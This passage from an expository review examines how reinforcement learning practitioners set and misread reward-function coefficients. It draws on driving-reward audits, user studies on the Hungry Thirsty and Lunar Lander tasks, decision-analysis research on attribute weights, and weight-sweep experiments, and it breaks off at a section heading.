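Knox and colleagues report how the teams set their weights but not what the teams thought the weights meant, so the audit is better evidence about the reward functions than about their designers' beliefs. Some teams may have thought that a penalty of 10 strongly discouraged collisions, while others may have just needed a number that made training work and never asked what crash rate it implied.

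Readers could not have checked the reward functions in most of these papers, because only one of the ten described its task in full. Even the first author of the highway paper did not know how much simulated time a frame represented, although the car could earn a point on every frame. Knox and colleagues conjecture that incomplete descriptions go together with faulty rewards. But a full description was not enough to prevent a fault in CIRL, the one paper that gave one, because its reward function still failed the parking test.

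Better weights would not have fixed every fault in these reward functions. Knox and colleagues judged that all ten leave out at least one thing that matters in driving, such as fuel use or the passengers' experience, though they call this judgement highly subjective. Of the 19 publications, 13 also reward habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. In the racing game, that reward stopped the car from taking the fastest line.

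### Driving rewards since the audit

Two later reviews cover more papers but do not repeat the calculation of returns. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most designers simply add up the terms, while many others tune weights by hand. They warn that a collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the other rewards. Yet they write that a plain sum gives safety the same weight as progress and sets no priorities. One of the plain sums they cite is LeTS-Drive's, in which a collision at typical speed subtracts over 2,300 points and a time step subtracts 0.1. The terms have no separate coefficients because their sizes already set the priorities. This suggests that even specialists can mistake equal coefficients for equal importance.

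Abouelazm and colleagues found no method for validating driving rewards except Knox and colleagues' checks, and they consider those checks hard to apply by hand. Searching for every possible loophole is hard, but the parking test takes a few lines of arithmetic once someone knows the length of a trip and of a time step.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator. It lists the reward terms each paper uses and whether the car receives them at every step or only occasionally. Collision penalties, speed rewards and penalties for straying from the lane centre are among the most common. The review doesn't compare coefficients, so it can't show how many of these reward functions would fail the parking test.

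Individual papers suggest that practice has changed only partly. Additive rewards remain in use, for example in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026). In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the car earns 25 points for arriving and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If we count only arrivals and vehicle collisions, and staying parked scores zero, then driving scores no worse than parking even when the car crashes on five trips out of seven. Safe reinforcement learning usually controls risk outside the reward as well, so the trained car may be much more careful than these numbers suggest.

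*DriveMind* describes an older reward function with weights of 10 for collisions, 1 for speed, 2 for lane keeping and 0.5 for steering. It bases its claim that collisions carry "the heaviest penalty to enforce safety" on these coefficients alone.

Some recent papers report their weights more fully. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, prints every coefficient for two reward functions, whose collision coefficients are 0.5 and 3.0. *Driving is a Game* (2025), a planning paper, lists its weights and tests other combinations. Changing the weights made little difference to performance, but removing whole terms noticeably hurt it. This suggests that performance isn't always sensitive to the exact weights, though the evidence comes from one planner and mainly one benchmark.

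Other designers have replaced the plain weighted sum. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by factors for safety, comfort and rule-following, and treats collisions separately. In *RefineDrive* (2026), a trajectory earns points for progress only if it meets the hard safety conditions, and any trajectory that meets them outscores any that doesn't. Under this rule, a car that crashes halfway can't outscore one that stays parked, provided that staying parked counts as safe.

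A reward function can rank trajectories correctly and still fail the second test. In an invented example, an unsafe trajectory scores 0, parking scores 1 and a successful trip scores 2. The ranking is right, but the indifference point is a 50% crash rate, so a car that crashes on 49% of its trips scores higher on average by driving than by staying parked. Catching this requires comparing gambles as well as single trajectories. The measure in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, by Muslimani and colleagues, can do this because it checks a reward function against a person's ranking of distributions of trajectories. They caution that its results may mislead if the stated preferences don't match what the person believes. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) fits the weights to such preferences from the start.

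## Studies of practitioners choosing and writing rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to think aloud while writing a reward function for a simple task. More than half of these reward functions failed to describe the task. In two later experiments, practitioners chose between finished reward functions and tuned the coefficients for a simulated moon landing.

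### Four numbers for an agent that must drink before it eats

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some paths. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one square, eats, or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, so the agent should drink, walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty, and walk back.

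Participants had to write four rewards: for being hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, and fed and not thirsty. In that order, the task metric corresponds to [0, 0, 1, 1], and all the available learning algorithms could learn from those values. Even so, 29 of the 30 participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent.

Most participants were PhD students, and the others were master's students, advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. They had an hour, chose the discount factor and learning algorithm themselves, and had to train at least three agents before submitting their best design. Those whose designs produced one of the ten best agents won a $10 bonus.

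Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward function and discount factor. They counted the reward function as valid if this policy kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy for the task. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were as far apart as possible. So 16 participants (53%) failed to write a reward function that worked in every layout, and at least 11 of them had chosen four numbers that worked at the shorter distance but not at the longer one.

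### Why one agent would drink for ever

One participant, P25, submitted a reward function that gave 1.0 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1.0 for being hungry and thirsty. P25 had ranked the situations in that order, reasoning that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. Under this reward function, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink for ever.

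A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the two grids in the study. The agent walks towards the food, eats if it gets there in time, and turns back as soon as it is thirsty. If each drink keeps thirst away until the next step, an average round trip looks like this, without discounting:

| Situation | Points per step | Steps per trip | Points per trip |
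|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 6.7 | −6.74 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 6.5 | 1.95 |
| Fed but thirsty | −0.35 | 0.4 | −0.14 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.49 |

The trip takes about 17 steps and loses about 1.4 points, while drinking for 17 steps earns 5.1 points. Being fed and not thirsty earns over three times as much per step as drinking, but the agent spends only about a fifth of its time in that state. It spends nearly twice as long walking back thirsty, which loses 1.0 point per step.

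This failure came from the distances between P25's numbers, not from P25's ranking of the four situations. The numbers [−1.0, −0.5, −0.6, 1.0] give the same ranking but make the round trips the better policy at nine steps, because the round trips lose about 0.39 points per step and staying at the water loses 0.5.

The break-even coefficient also depends on the layout. Another participant, P23, submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. By the same calculation, the second number has to be below about 0.66 if the food is three steps away and below about 0.32 if it is nine steps away. P23's 0.5 meets the first limit but not the second, which agrees with Booth and colleagues' finding that P23's reward function worked with food and water in adjacent corners but not in opposite ones.

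In the session, P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water" than look for food. The submitted reward function still contains such a reward. Perhaps P23 realised this too late to change it. Or P23 may have thought that 0.5 was small enough, since a designer can know that rewards accumulate without knowing the break-even value.

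### What the experts said while they worked

Booth and colleagues analysed notes of what the 30 participants said and found that 83% talked about ranking the situations by how good they were, as P25 did. Only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent is in each situation. Booth and colleagues conclude that this neglect of accumulation was the main cause of the invalid reward functions. They also cite earlier work in which non-experts took a similarly short-sighted view when training agents by giving feedback.

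This is the most direct evidence so far that designers misread reward coefficients. Participants could look up the rules of the task, the discount factor and the episode length, so missing documentation can't explain most of the errors. But about 25 people ranked situations and only 16 submitted invalid reward functions, so at least nine who ranked situations succeeded. What people say aloud is also an incomplete record of what they think.

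Some participants may never have watched an agent in the hardest layouts, where the food and water were in opposite corners. The study placed the food and water at random for each new agent, and a third of the possible layouts put them in opposite corners. If all layouts were equally likely, someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing one of these. Participants did know that their reward function had to work in every layout.

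The discount factor may explain other failures, because Booth and colleagues tested each reward function with the discount factor that the participant had chosen. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward nine steps away counts for 0.2% of its value, so a sensible set of four numbers could fail the test. The 53% therefore includes any failures caused by the discount factor as well as those caused by the rewards.

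Trial and error did not reliably lead people to better reward functions either. They tried about four each. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. P20, for example, abandoned [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which kept an agent fed for about 28 steps per episode with one of these algorithms, and submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which kept it fed for about 0.2. The submitted numbers divided by 100 are close to the abandoned ones. The larger scale doesn't change the best policy, but it may have made learning harder.

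Booth (2024) describes the task as "a trivial setting" in *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*. Real reward functions usually have more terms and are used in less predictable environments, so mistakes could be more common in practice. But designers usually have more than an hour, and many have more experience than the students who made up most of this sample.

### Choosing between two written reward functions

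Muslimani and colleagues used Hungry Thirsty for an experiment that was closer to code review. Their 11 participants, all of whom had done reinforcement learning research, saw two finished reward functions at a time and chose the one that better matched an expert's preferences. They first read the rules, took a short quiz and played the game. They also saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips. The ranking was presented as the expert's but came from the task metric, the number of steps on which the agent was fed.

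Each participant made four choices using only the reward functions and the ranked clips, four more with an alignment score for each reward function, and another four with the score and a plot comparing the rankings. The researchers counted a choice as correct if agents trained with the chosen reward function did better than agents trained with the other, on average over three learning algorithms and a range of settings.

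Participants chose correctly 65% of the time without the score (about 29 of 44 choices), 93% with the score (41), and 95% with both the score and the plot (42). Guessing would give 22 correct choices on average. Without the score, six of the 11 participants did no better than guessing, although they could see every coefficient and knew the rules of the task.

### How the alignment score works

The score is called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person first ranks some trajectories, or gambles between trajectories, and the software ranks them again by their expected returns under the reward function. It then compares the two rankings one pair at a time:

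score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and −1 means the rankings are exactly opposite.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with the driving rewards used earlier: 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. They add a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 4, so the reward function ranks it above parking, but a person would probably prefer to park. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

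Raising the crash penalty from 50 to 90 makes the gamble and parking tie under the reward function, and the score rises to about 0.91. Any larger penalty, whether 91 or 91 million, gives a score of 1. If the comparisons left out the gamble, even the original penalty of 50 would give a score of 1. The score therefore depends on which comparisons the person makes, and a perfect score means only that the reward function matches those comparisons.

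All 12 Hungry Thirsty trajectories came from one layout, with food and water in adjacent corners, so the score can't directly test whether a reward function works in layouts where food and water are far apart. Many of Booth and colleagues' participants went wrong in those layouts.

### What the choices tested

Participants who saw the score could choose well by picking the reward function with the higher score, without reading the functions. Their improvement shows that the score was a good guide to how well agents would learn, and that people used it. It doesn't show that they got better at reading coefficients, although most said the score, with or without the plot, helped them understand the reward functions.

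The choices without the score are more informative, but they mostly test for one trap. These are three of the 12 pairs, with the average number of fed steps per episode after training:

| Better reward function | Fed steps | Worse reward function | Fed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−5, 0, 3.25, 5] | 31.6 | [−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5] | 1.2 |
| [0, 0, 10, 10] | 49.7 | [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1] | 1.6 |
| [−0.9, −0.7, −0.4, 1.1] | 39.1 | [−1, 0, 0.5, 1] | 30.8 |

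In 11 of the 12 pairs, the worse reward function gives points for being hungry but not thirsty, and the better one doesn't. In all 12, the better reward function has the lower second number. Anyone who saw that an agent could collect points by staying at the water could therefore get nearly every choice right without calculating any break-even values. Surprisingly many practitioners missed this, but the result may not carry over to reward functions with other faults.

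The second pair is harder to interpret. By the round-trip calculation, walking to the food is better than staying at the water under both reward functions, whether the food is three or nine steps away, but agents trained with [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1] hardly ever ate. The learning algorithms probably settled on the small, steady reward at the water instead of finding the better policy. The same reward function is the worse option in four of the 12 pairs. In these pairs, someone who worked out the best policies correctly could still choose wrongly, because the correct answer depended on how well the algorithms learned.

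Three participants chose correctly every time without the score. Someone guessing would have a one in 16 chance of this, and three or more of 11 guessers would manage it only about 3% of the time, so some practitioners probably can read reward functions like these. Still, one of the three complained that it was very hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Six others took more time without the score than with it and still chose less well, so spending longer did not reliably help.

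### Tuning eight weights for a moon landing

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* tested the same score on a harder task, Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. The 11 practitioners all had a master's degree or a doctorate. They read descriptions and pseudocode for eight reward terms and set the coefficients to match an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. After every change, they all saw the new return for each clip, and six of them also saw the alignment score. Nobody trained an agent during the session, so participants had to judge the coefficients without seeing the behaviour they would produce.

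The researchers then trained agents with each participant's final coefficients and ran them 125 times. On average, the agents landed on the pad in 63% of runs for participants who had seen the score and 20% for those who had not. Participants without the score still had considerable help, since they could check whether their coefficients gave the expert's preferred clip a higher return.

The group averages are a poor summary because the groups were small and results varied widely within them. In the group without the score, one person's agents landed on the pad 99% of the time and the other four people's agents never did. In the group with the score, three people's agents landed almost every time, and the other three people's agents landed 60%, 17% and 0% of the time. The difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.04 on a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would roughly double that.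 If one more person without the score had succeeded, that group's average would have been about 40%.

Three people rewarded the wrong behavior, which is a different error from misjudging the size of a weight. Two of them gave the distance term the wrong sign and so rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad, and the third rewarded it for crashing. None of their agents landed on the pad. The distance mistake is easy to make because the term measures the change in distance, so it needs a negative coefficient to reward getting closer. These people also had the three lowest alignment scores, so a low score can be a sign of this kind of mistake, though one of them made it with the score on the screen.

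### Two nearly identical sets of weights

Two participants chose almost the same coefficients and got opposite results:

| Term | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distance from the pad | −1 | −1 |
| Change in speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Change in tilt | −1 | −0.1 |
| Change in number of legs touching the ground | 1 | 1 |
| Side engine in use | −0.1 | 0 |
| Main engine in use | −0.1 | 0 |
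| Crash | −10 | −10 |
| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |
| **Alignment score** | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| **Landings on the pad** | 0% | 100% |

The first four terms measure changes, so without discounting, their totals depend only on how the flight starts and ends, as with potential-based shaping. If the lander starts 1.4 units from the pad, closing that distance earns 1.4 points in total. The engine terms apply at every step an engine fires. At 0.1 points per step, firing one engine for 14 steps cancels the reward for the whole approach, and firing it for 100 steps cancels the bonus for landing.

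The engine penalties therefore most likely caused the failure, though nobody tested this by retraining an agent without them. If they did, one of the smallest coefficients in the column was responsible, as the step penalty was for the delivery robot.

Choosing by alignment score would have been a mistake here, because the coefficients that failed had the higher score. In another case, a participant gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This reward function had an alignment score of 0.73, but the agents landed on the pad in only 17% of runs. Such a reward function may describe the goal well and match an expert's preferences, but give an agent too little guidance early in training for it to learn.

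None of these three studies separates errors of scale from other errors. In Hungry Thirsty, all four rewards depend on yes-or-no conditions, so nobody could misread a unit, and people mainly misjudged how long each situation lasts. In Lunar Lander, the terms have different scales, but participants also got signs wrong, and some agents may have failed to learn from reasonable coefficients. A cleaner test would show two groups the same reward function, with speed in metres per second for one and centimetres per second for the other, and ask what the agent will do. If people treat coefficients as measures of importance, the two groups should give different answers.

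### What people learn from seeing the weights

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes how earlier studies measured people's understanding of a robot's reward function. Some, for example, asked people to predict the robot's actions, while others asked them to rate how helpful an explanation was. A person could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

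*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many ways of explaining reward functions of varying complexity. People understood less and worked harder as the number of terms grew. But showing them the reward function directly worked at every level of complexity, which seems to contradict the poor results from practitioners who could see every coefficient.

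The two findings may concern different kinds of understanding. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward function matches an agent's. A statistical analysis found two separate components: whether the person has the right terms and weights in mind, and whether the person's policy for that reward function matches the agent's. Displaying the weights should help most with the first, but a reviewer also needs the second. The analysis supports treating the two as different skills, but it doesn't show how often people who know the weights expect the wrong behaviour.

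Complete information about the reward function also increased people's workload in Sanneman's experiments, and simplified summaries were a promising compromise if they suited the task and the user. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization*, link workload to how complex an explanation is and understanding to how informative it is, and automatically generate summaries that balance the two. A useful summary for someone reviewing a reward function might list how much each term adds to the return under several policies. But these experiments tested explanations for people working with robots, so they can't show whether such a summary would help a reviewer catch a badly chosen weight.

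## Research on how people judge importance weights

Decision analysts also use weighted sums, to help people choose among a few options, such as apartments, jobs or sites for a power plant. Each option gets a score on every *attribute*, such as rent or distance from work, and the analyst multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. The person choosing supplies the weights, and researchers have tested since the 1970s whether people can supply the right ones. None of the experiments below used a reward function.

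### Why a weight depends on the range

Analysts usually rescale each attribute so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 100. The weight then has to reflect the value of going from worst to best. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, give the example of a tenant who values a $20 cut in rent as much as living 5 miles from work instead of 15. If the $20 is worth 10 points on the rent scale and the ten miles are worth 50 points on the distance scale, rent needs five times the weight of distance for the two changes to count equally. If the apartments on offer are all between 5 and 15 miles from work, the same ten miles are worth the full 100 points, and rent needs ten times the weight, even though the tenant's preferences are the same.

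This rule applies only to rescaled attributes. If the sum uses plain dollars and miles, its weights are points per dollar and points per mile, and the tenant can keep the same weights for any list of apartments. But anyone reading those weights still needs to know the ranges, because distance can't affect the choice if every apartment is equally far from work. Reward functions for legged robots mix rescaled terms with terms in plain units.

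In everyday speech, people call one thing more important than another without mentioning amounts. A commuter who says that time matters more than money may pay $10 to save an hour but not to save a minute. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) quotes an earlier book in which Keeney called insufficient attention to the range of amounts involved "the most common critical mistake".

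### Experiments with changed ranges

In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, 24 psychology students weighted six attributes of five apartments and six attributes of five possible sites for a natural gas plant. The instructions were to take ranges into account. The researchers then changed the range of one attribute in each problem, for example from 0–20 break-ins a year to 0–15, and asked for new weights. Four students could not follow the procedure. Of the other 20 students' 40 answers, 19 moved the weight in the right direction, 16 moved it in the wrong direction and five left it unchanged. However, the changes they should have made were mostly small, so random variation could have hidden some real adjustment.

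The second experiment used a much larger change. In it, 69 students considered three cars that differed in heaviness and in mileage, which was 10, 20 or 30 miles per gallon. The students learned that mileage had twice the weight of heaviness. Then every car's mileage doubled, which should have changed the ratio of the weights from 2:1 to 4:1. Of the 34 students asked whether the weights should change, 24 said no and five gave exactly the right answer. The researchers told the other 35 that the weights should change. Fourteen of them lowered the weight on mileage, seven raised it, and most of the rest gave weights that did not add up to 1.

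The 14 students who lowered the weight on mileage may have been thinking about fuel use. Going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons over 100 miles, but going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3, so someone who thinks about fuel should give mileage less weight after the change. The experiment's scores treated every extra mile per gallon as equally valuable, which makes 4:1 the right answer, but a student could easily have missed that.

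Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjusted their weights too little under both of the methods they tested. The shortfall was larger when people stated the ratios directly than when the researchers estimated the weights by regression. They measured the adjustment with an index:

index = (new ratio − old ratio) / (correct ratio − old ratio)

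Here a ratio is the attribute's weight divided by the sum of all the other weights. An index of 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. In the car problem, a student who answered 3:1 would score 0.5. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports that von Nitzsch and Weber's results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. A student with that mean score would have moved from 2:1 to about 2.7:1.

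Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking for weights. As Baron describes the task, people judged job offers with salaries from $25,000 to $35,000 and either 10 to 20 or 5 to 25 days of vacation. Doubling the range of vacation days should double the weight on vacation relative to salary. When people simply rated importance, the weight did not rise significantly. It did rise with the other two methods, though by less than it should have. Monat gives these values for the index:

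| Method | What the person judges | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Direct importance | how important each attribute is | 0.12 |
| Swing weights | how much each step from worst to best is worth | 0.62 |
| Trade-offs | what size one change must be to match another | 0.63 to 0.78 |

A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, found the same order. Swing and trade-off weights changed with the range significantly more than direct ratios did, and more than weights from the analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights from many pairwise comparisons of attributes.

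Insufficient adjustment often has little effect on the final choice. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' weights led to a different best option than the correct weights in only three of 40 cases. Monat constructed an example in which the error does matter. Three cars cost within $200 of one another, and the cheapest is the worst in almost every other way, but the buyer gives price 70% of the weight. The cheapest car ranks first by a wide margin if the buyer ignores the price range, and still ranks first by a narrow margin at an index of 0.62. So the error matters most when an attribute with a high weight hardly varies among the options.

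### Swing weighting

Swing weighting asks about the step from worst to best on each attribute. Suppose someone is choosing among three apartments:

| Apartment | Monthly rent | Commute | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 20 minutes | 50 square metres |
| B | $950 | 30 minutes | 60 square metres |
| C | $900 | 60 minutes | 55 square metres |

The analyst then goes through these steps:

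1. Imagine an apartment that is the worst on everything, with a rent of $1,000, a commute of 60 minutes and 50 square metres.
2. Ask which single attribute the person would most like to move to its best level. Suppose it is the commute, from 60 minutes to 20. That swing gets 100 points.
3. Ask how much each of the other swings is worth in comparison. Suppose that paying $100 less is worth half as much, or 50 points, and that ten more square metres are worth 20.
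4. Score each apartment by how far it goes from worst to best on each attribute. Apartment B earns half of the 50 points for rent, three quarters of the 100 for the commute, and all 20 for floor area.

Apartment B scores 120, A scores 100 and C scores 60. The same person, thinking of rents of all sizes, might well say that rent matters twice as much as the commute. With 100 points for rent and 50 for the commute, C would score 110 and B 107.5, so the person would choose C and travel an extra half hour each way to save $50 a month.

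The swing weights can also be turned into coefficients like those in reward functions. If 40 minutes are worth 100 points and every minute counts equally, each minute is worth 2.5 points. In the same way, each dollar is worth half a point. If an apartment at $1,500 joins the list, the swing weight for rent rises from 50 to 300, but each dollar is still worth half a point.

Some people go through these steps and still answer as if the question were about importance in general. Monat had 42 students and staff at an American university use swing weights to compare three cars whose prices again differed by only $200. The method ranked the best car first for 41 of them, but for six it ranked the worst car above the second-best, which cost $100 more. For most participants, the ranking matched what Monat expected, and their median weight on price fell from 0.32 when they rated importance to 0.11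 when they judged the swing. For those whose ranking was wrong, it fell only from 0.36 to 0.33. In a similar test with televisions, where the price difference was $9, 23% of the rankings had the same fault.

These tests favour Monat's own alternative, which lets people keep their general importance weights. Each person names a terrible price and an excellent one, and the analyst scores the options between those limits. This method produced no wrong rankings for the cars or the televisions, but Monat designed these choices to expose the weakness of swing weighting and decided which ranking was correct. Von Nitzsch and Weber had found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than the others. Monat replies that those ranges still came from the options on offer.

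### When ignoring the range is correct

Monat lists eight studies of range sensitivity. One, by Beattie and Baron in 1991, counts against people's judgement because five of its six experiments found no effect of range. But Baron considers this result encouraging. The participants rated whole options, such as a purchase with a certain price and travel time, and the researchers used the ratings to work out how much money made up for an extra hour of travel. That amount should not depend on which other options are on the list, so a person whose trade-offs ignore the range is consistent.

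People may therefore be better at comparing whole options than at stating weights. The evidence is mixed. Mellers and Cooke found in 1994 that the range did affect such trade-offs, even for something as easy to understand as an apartment's distance from campus. Baron could not fully explain the disagreement, and he became more pessimistic about ratings of whole options after finding another distortion in them.

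### Judging a change by the total

People misjudge a change because they see it as a share of the total. Baron starts from a question by Tversky and Kahneman, in which a shopper can save $5 by driving 20 minutes to another store. Most people would make the trip to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but very few would for a $125 jacket.

Baron then asked 53 people, nearly all students, how much extra time or money they would spend on a purchase, and used their answers to calculate what an hour was worth to them. An hour was worth $16 in one question about a CD player priced at around $100, and $29 in the matching question about a television at three times the price. In all four matched pairs of questions, tripling the prices roughly doubled the value of an hour.

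A related mistake is to use an average rate where the decision depends on the marginal rate, the rate on the next unit. Suppose a country taxes nothing on the first $20,000 of income and 40% on the rest. Someone who earns $30,000 pays $4,000, an average of 13%. If they use the average to decide whether to work overtime, they will expect to keep $87 of an extra $100, but they will keep only $60. Economists Liebman and Zeckhauser have proposed that taxpayers make this mistake, which they call *ironing*. The shopping experiments support this only indirectly, because they show that the total influences how people value a change, not that people mistake an average rate for a marginal one.

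A reviewer could make the same mistake when reading a training log. When the delivery robot drives carefully at a step cost of 0.05, a crash penalty of 200 subtracts only 0.2 points per job on average, but the robot would drive fast without the penalty.

### How far the comparison with rewards holds

These experiments make it plausible that reviewers read a coefficient as a general statement of importance, but they don't establish it. Most of the participants were students answering hypothetical questions. They also chose their own weights, whereas many reviewers read weights that someone else wrote. The closest evidence from practitioners is the Hungry Thirsty study, but it mainly revealed a different error. Most participants ranked situations by how good they were, which overlooks how long each situation lasts.

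*A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* states that each weight in a weighted sum must be proportional to the value of a unit change in its attribute. A reward designer who meets this requirement has described the preferences correctly, but still doesn't know what the agent will do. A swing weight expresses how much of one thing a person would give up for another, but the agent's behaviour also depends on the marginal trade-off, which the environment determines.

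An analyst can read the worst and best rents off a list of apartments, but a reward reviewer has no such list of policies, because nobody knows before training which ones are possible. A term's definition sometimes gives a range, as with the effort penalty for the four-legged Ant robot, but the robot would reach the top of that range only by applying full torque at every joint. The useful range is the difference in effort between policies the designer might accept, which nobody knows until those policies have been trained.

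It is also unclear whether small errors in the weights are as harmless in training as they were with five apartments. The optimizer searches a far larger set of options, including some that no analyst would list, and a small change in a coefficient sometimes leads the optimizer to a very different option.

Swing weighting is poorly suited to shaping terms. A designer may be able to say how many late deliveries would be as bad as one crash. But if a walking robot gets a bonus for the time its feet spend in the air, and the designer cares only about how well it walks, moving that term from its worst value to its best is worth nothing in itself. The right size for the bonus depends on how it affects training.

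## Experiments that vary the weights

In a sweep, researchers train the same kind of agent many times, change a coefficient between runs, and record how the behaviour changes. This can show how sensitive behaviour is to a coefficient but not what a reader would have predicted, and none of the experiments below included readers' predictions. Even a sweep in which behaviour doesn't change can be evidence against treating coefficients as measures of importance, because someone who reads them that way would expect a bonus of 100 to have a different effect from a bonus of 0.5.

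### A bonus of 0.5 or 100

The arm-movement experiments in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* are the best evidence that exact weights sometimes matter little. The researchers trained over 500 policies, most of them for a simulated arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm faces four coloured buttons and has four seconds to press the one whose colour appears on a display. The reward is a bonus for a correct press, minus penalties for the finger's distance from the button and for effort.

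Without the effort penalty, every bonus coefficient tested from 0.5 to 100 led to 100% success. At 0 and 0.25, agents moved the finger to the button but usually failed to press it. This may be because a correct press brings up the next colour, which leaves the finger far from its new target, and the agent loses points until the finger gets there. An agent that hovers over the button delays this loss until the four seconds run out, and discounting makes a later loss count for less. A bonus of 0.25 may be too small to outweigh that advantage.

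The distance coefficient hardly mattered either over the values listed in the paper, which range from 0.1 to 10. That is a factor of 100, not the three orders of magnitude mentioned in its discussion.

The researchers tried effort coefficients from 0.05 to 20 under four definitions of effort, with the bonus coefficient at 8 and the distance coefficient at 1. Here, by contrast, success tended to fall as the effort coefficient rose above about 2. Above 10, agents trained under three of the four definitions failed the task or pressed only the button nearest to their starting position. High coefficients did the least harm under the fourth definition, which penalizes only the squared muscle signals.

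The bonus and the distance penalty both favour moving to the right button, so the agent rarely has to give up one to gain the other, and their ratio has little effect on what it does, but effort competes with both. The trial also ends when the agent earns the bonus, whereas the tracking task gives the bonus repeatedly. In that task, coefficients from 0.125 to 1 worked well, but a coefficient of 8 made the arm less accurate.

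### Penalties for side effects

A penalty for side effects nearly always competes with the main task. Weights & Biases' undated report *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes sweeps of such a penalty in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells live, spread and die by fixed rules. The agent has to remove some patterns or create new ones without damaging others.

In the removal task, the exact penalty made little difference as long as it was small. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell to nearly zero because the agent had stopped doing the task. This resembles the jump from one policy to another at a break-even coefficient. But as the penalty rose between these extremes, performance fell before side effects did. Agents that performed worse without being safer can't have learned the best policy for their penalty, since agents trained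 with a lower penalty did more of the task and caused no more damage. So the training was partly at fault, along with the balance of the reward.

The trade-off was more gradual in the creation task, where agents could earn a fairly high reward or cause few side effects, but not both. Weights & Biases rated the agents with this formula:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − steps/1,000) − 200 × side effects

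Every agent in the creation sweep scored below zero, which is the score for doing nothing for 1,000 steps. The score is a weighted sum, so this result depends on its coefficients. If reward and side effects are fractions of their maximum, an agent that completes the whole task in 1,000 steps scores below zero once it does more than 37.5% of the possible damage. Reducing the side-effect coefficient from 200 to 100 would raise that limit to 75%. Agents in the removal task mostly scored above zero.

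In a third task, the agent had to find an exit. It could walk through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that recover from damage. The penalty mattered much more than the discount factor, and larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but no setting reliably taught the agent to take the yellow route. The side-effect term should already favour that route, because damage to yellow patterns soon disappears. The agents probably failed to learn the difference between the two patterns, and no change to the coefficient could have fixed that.

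### The same weights with a more capable agent

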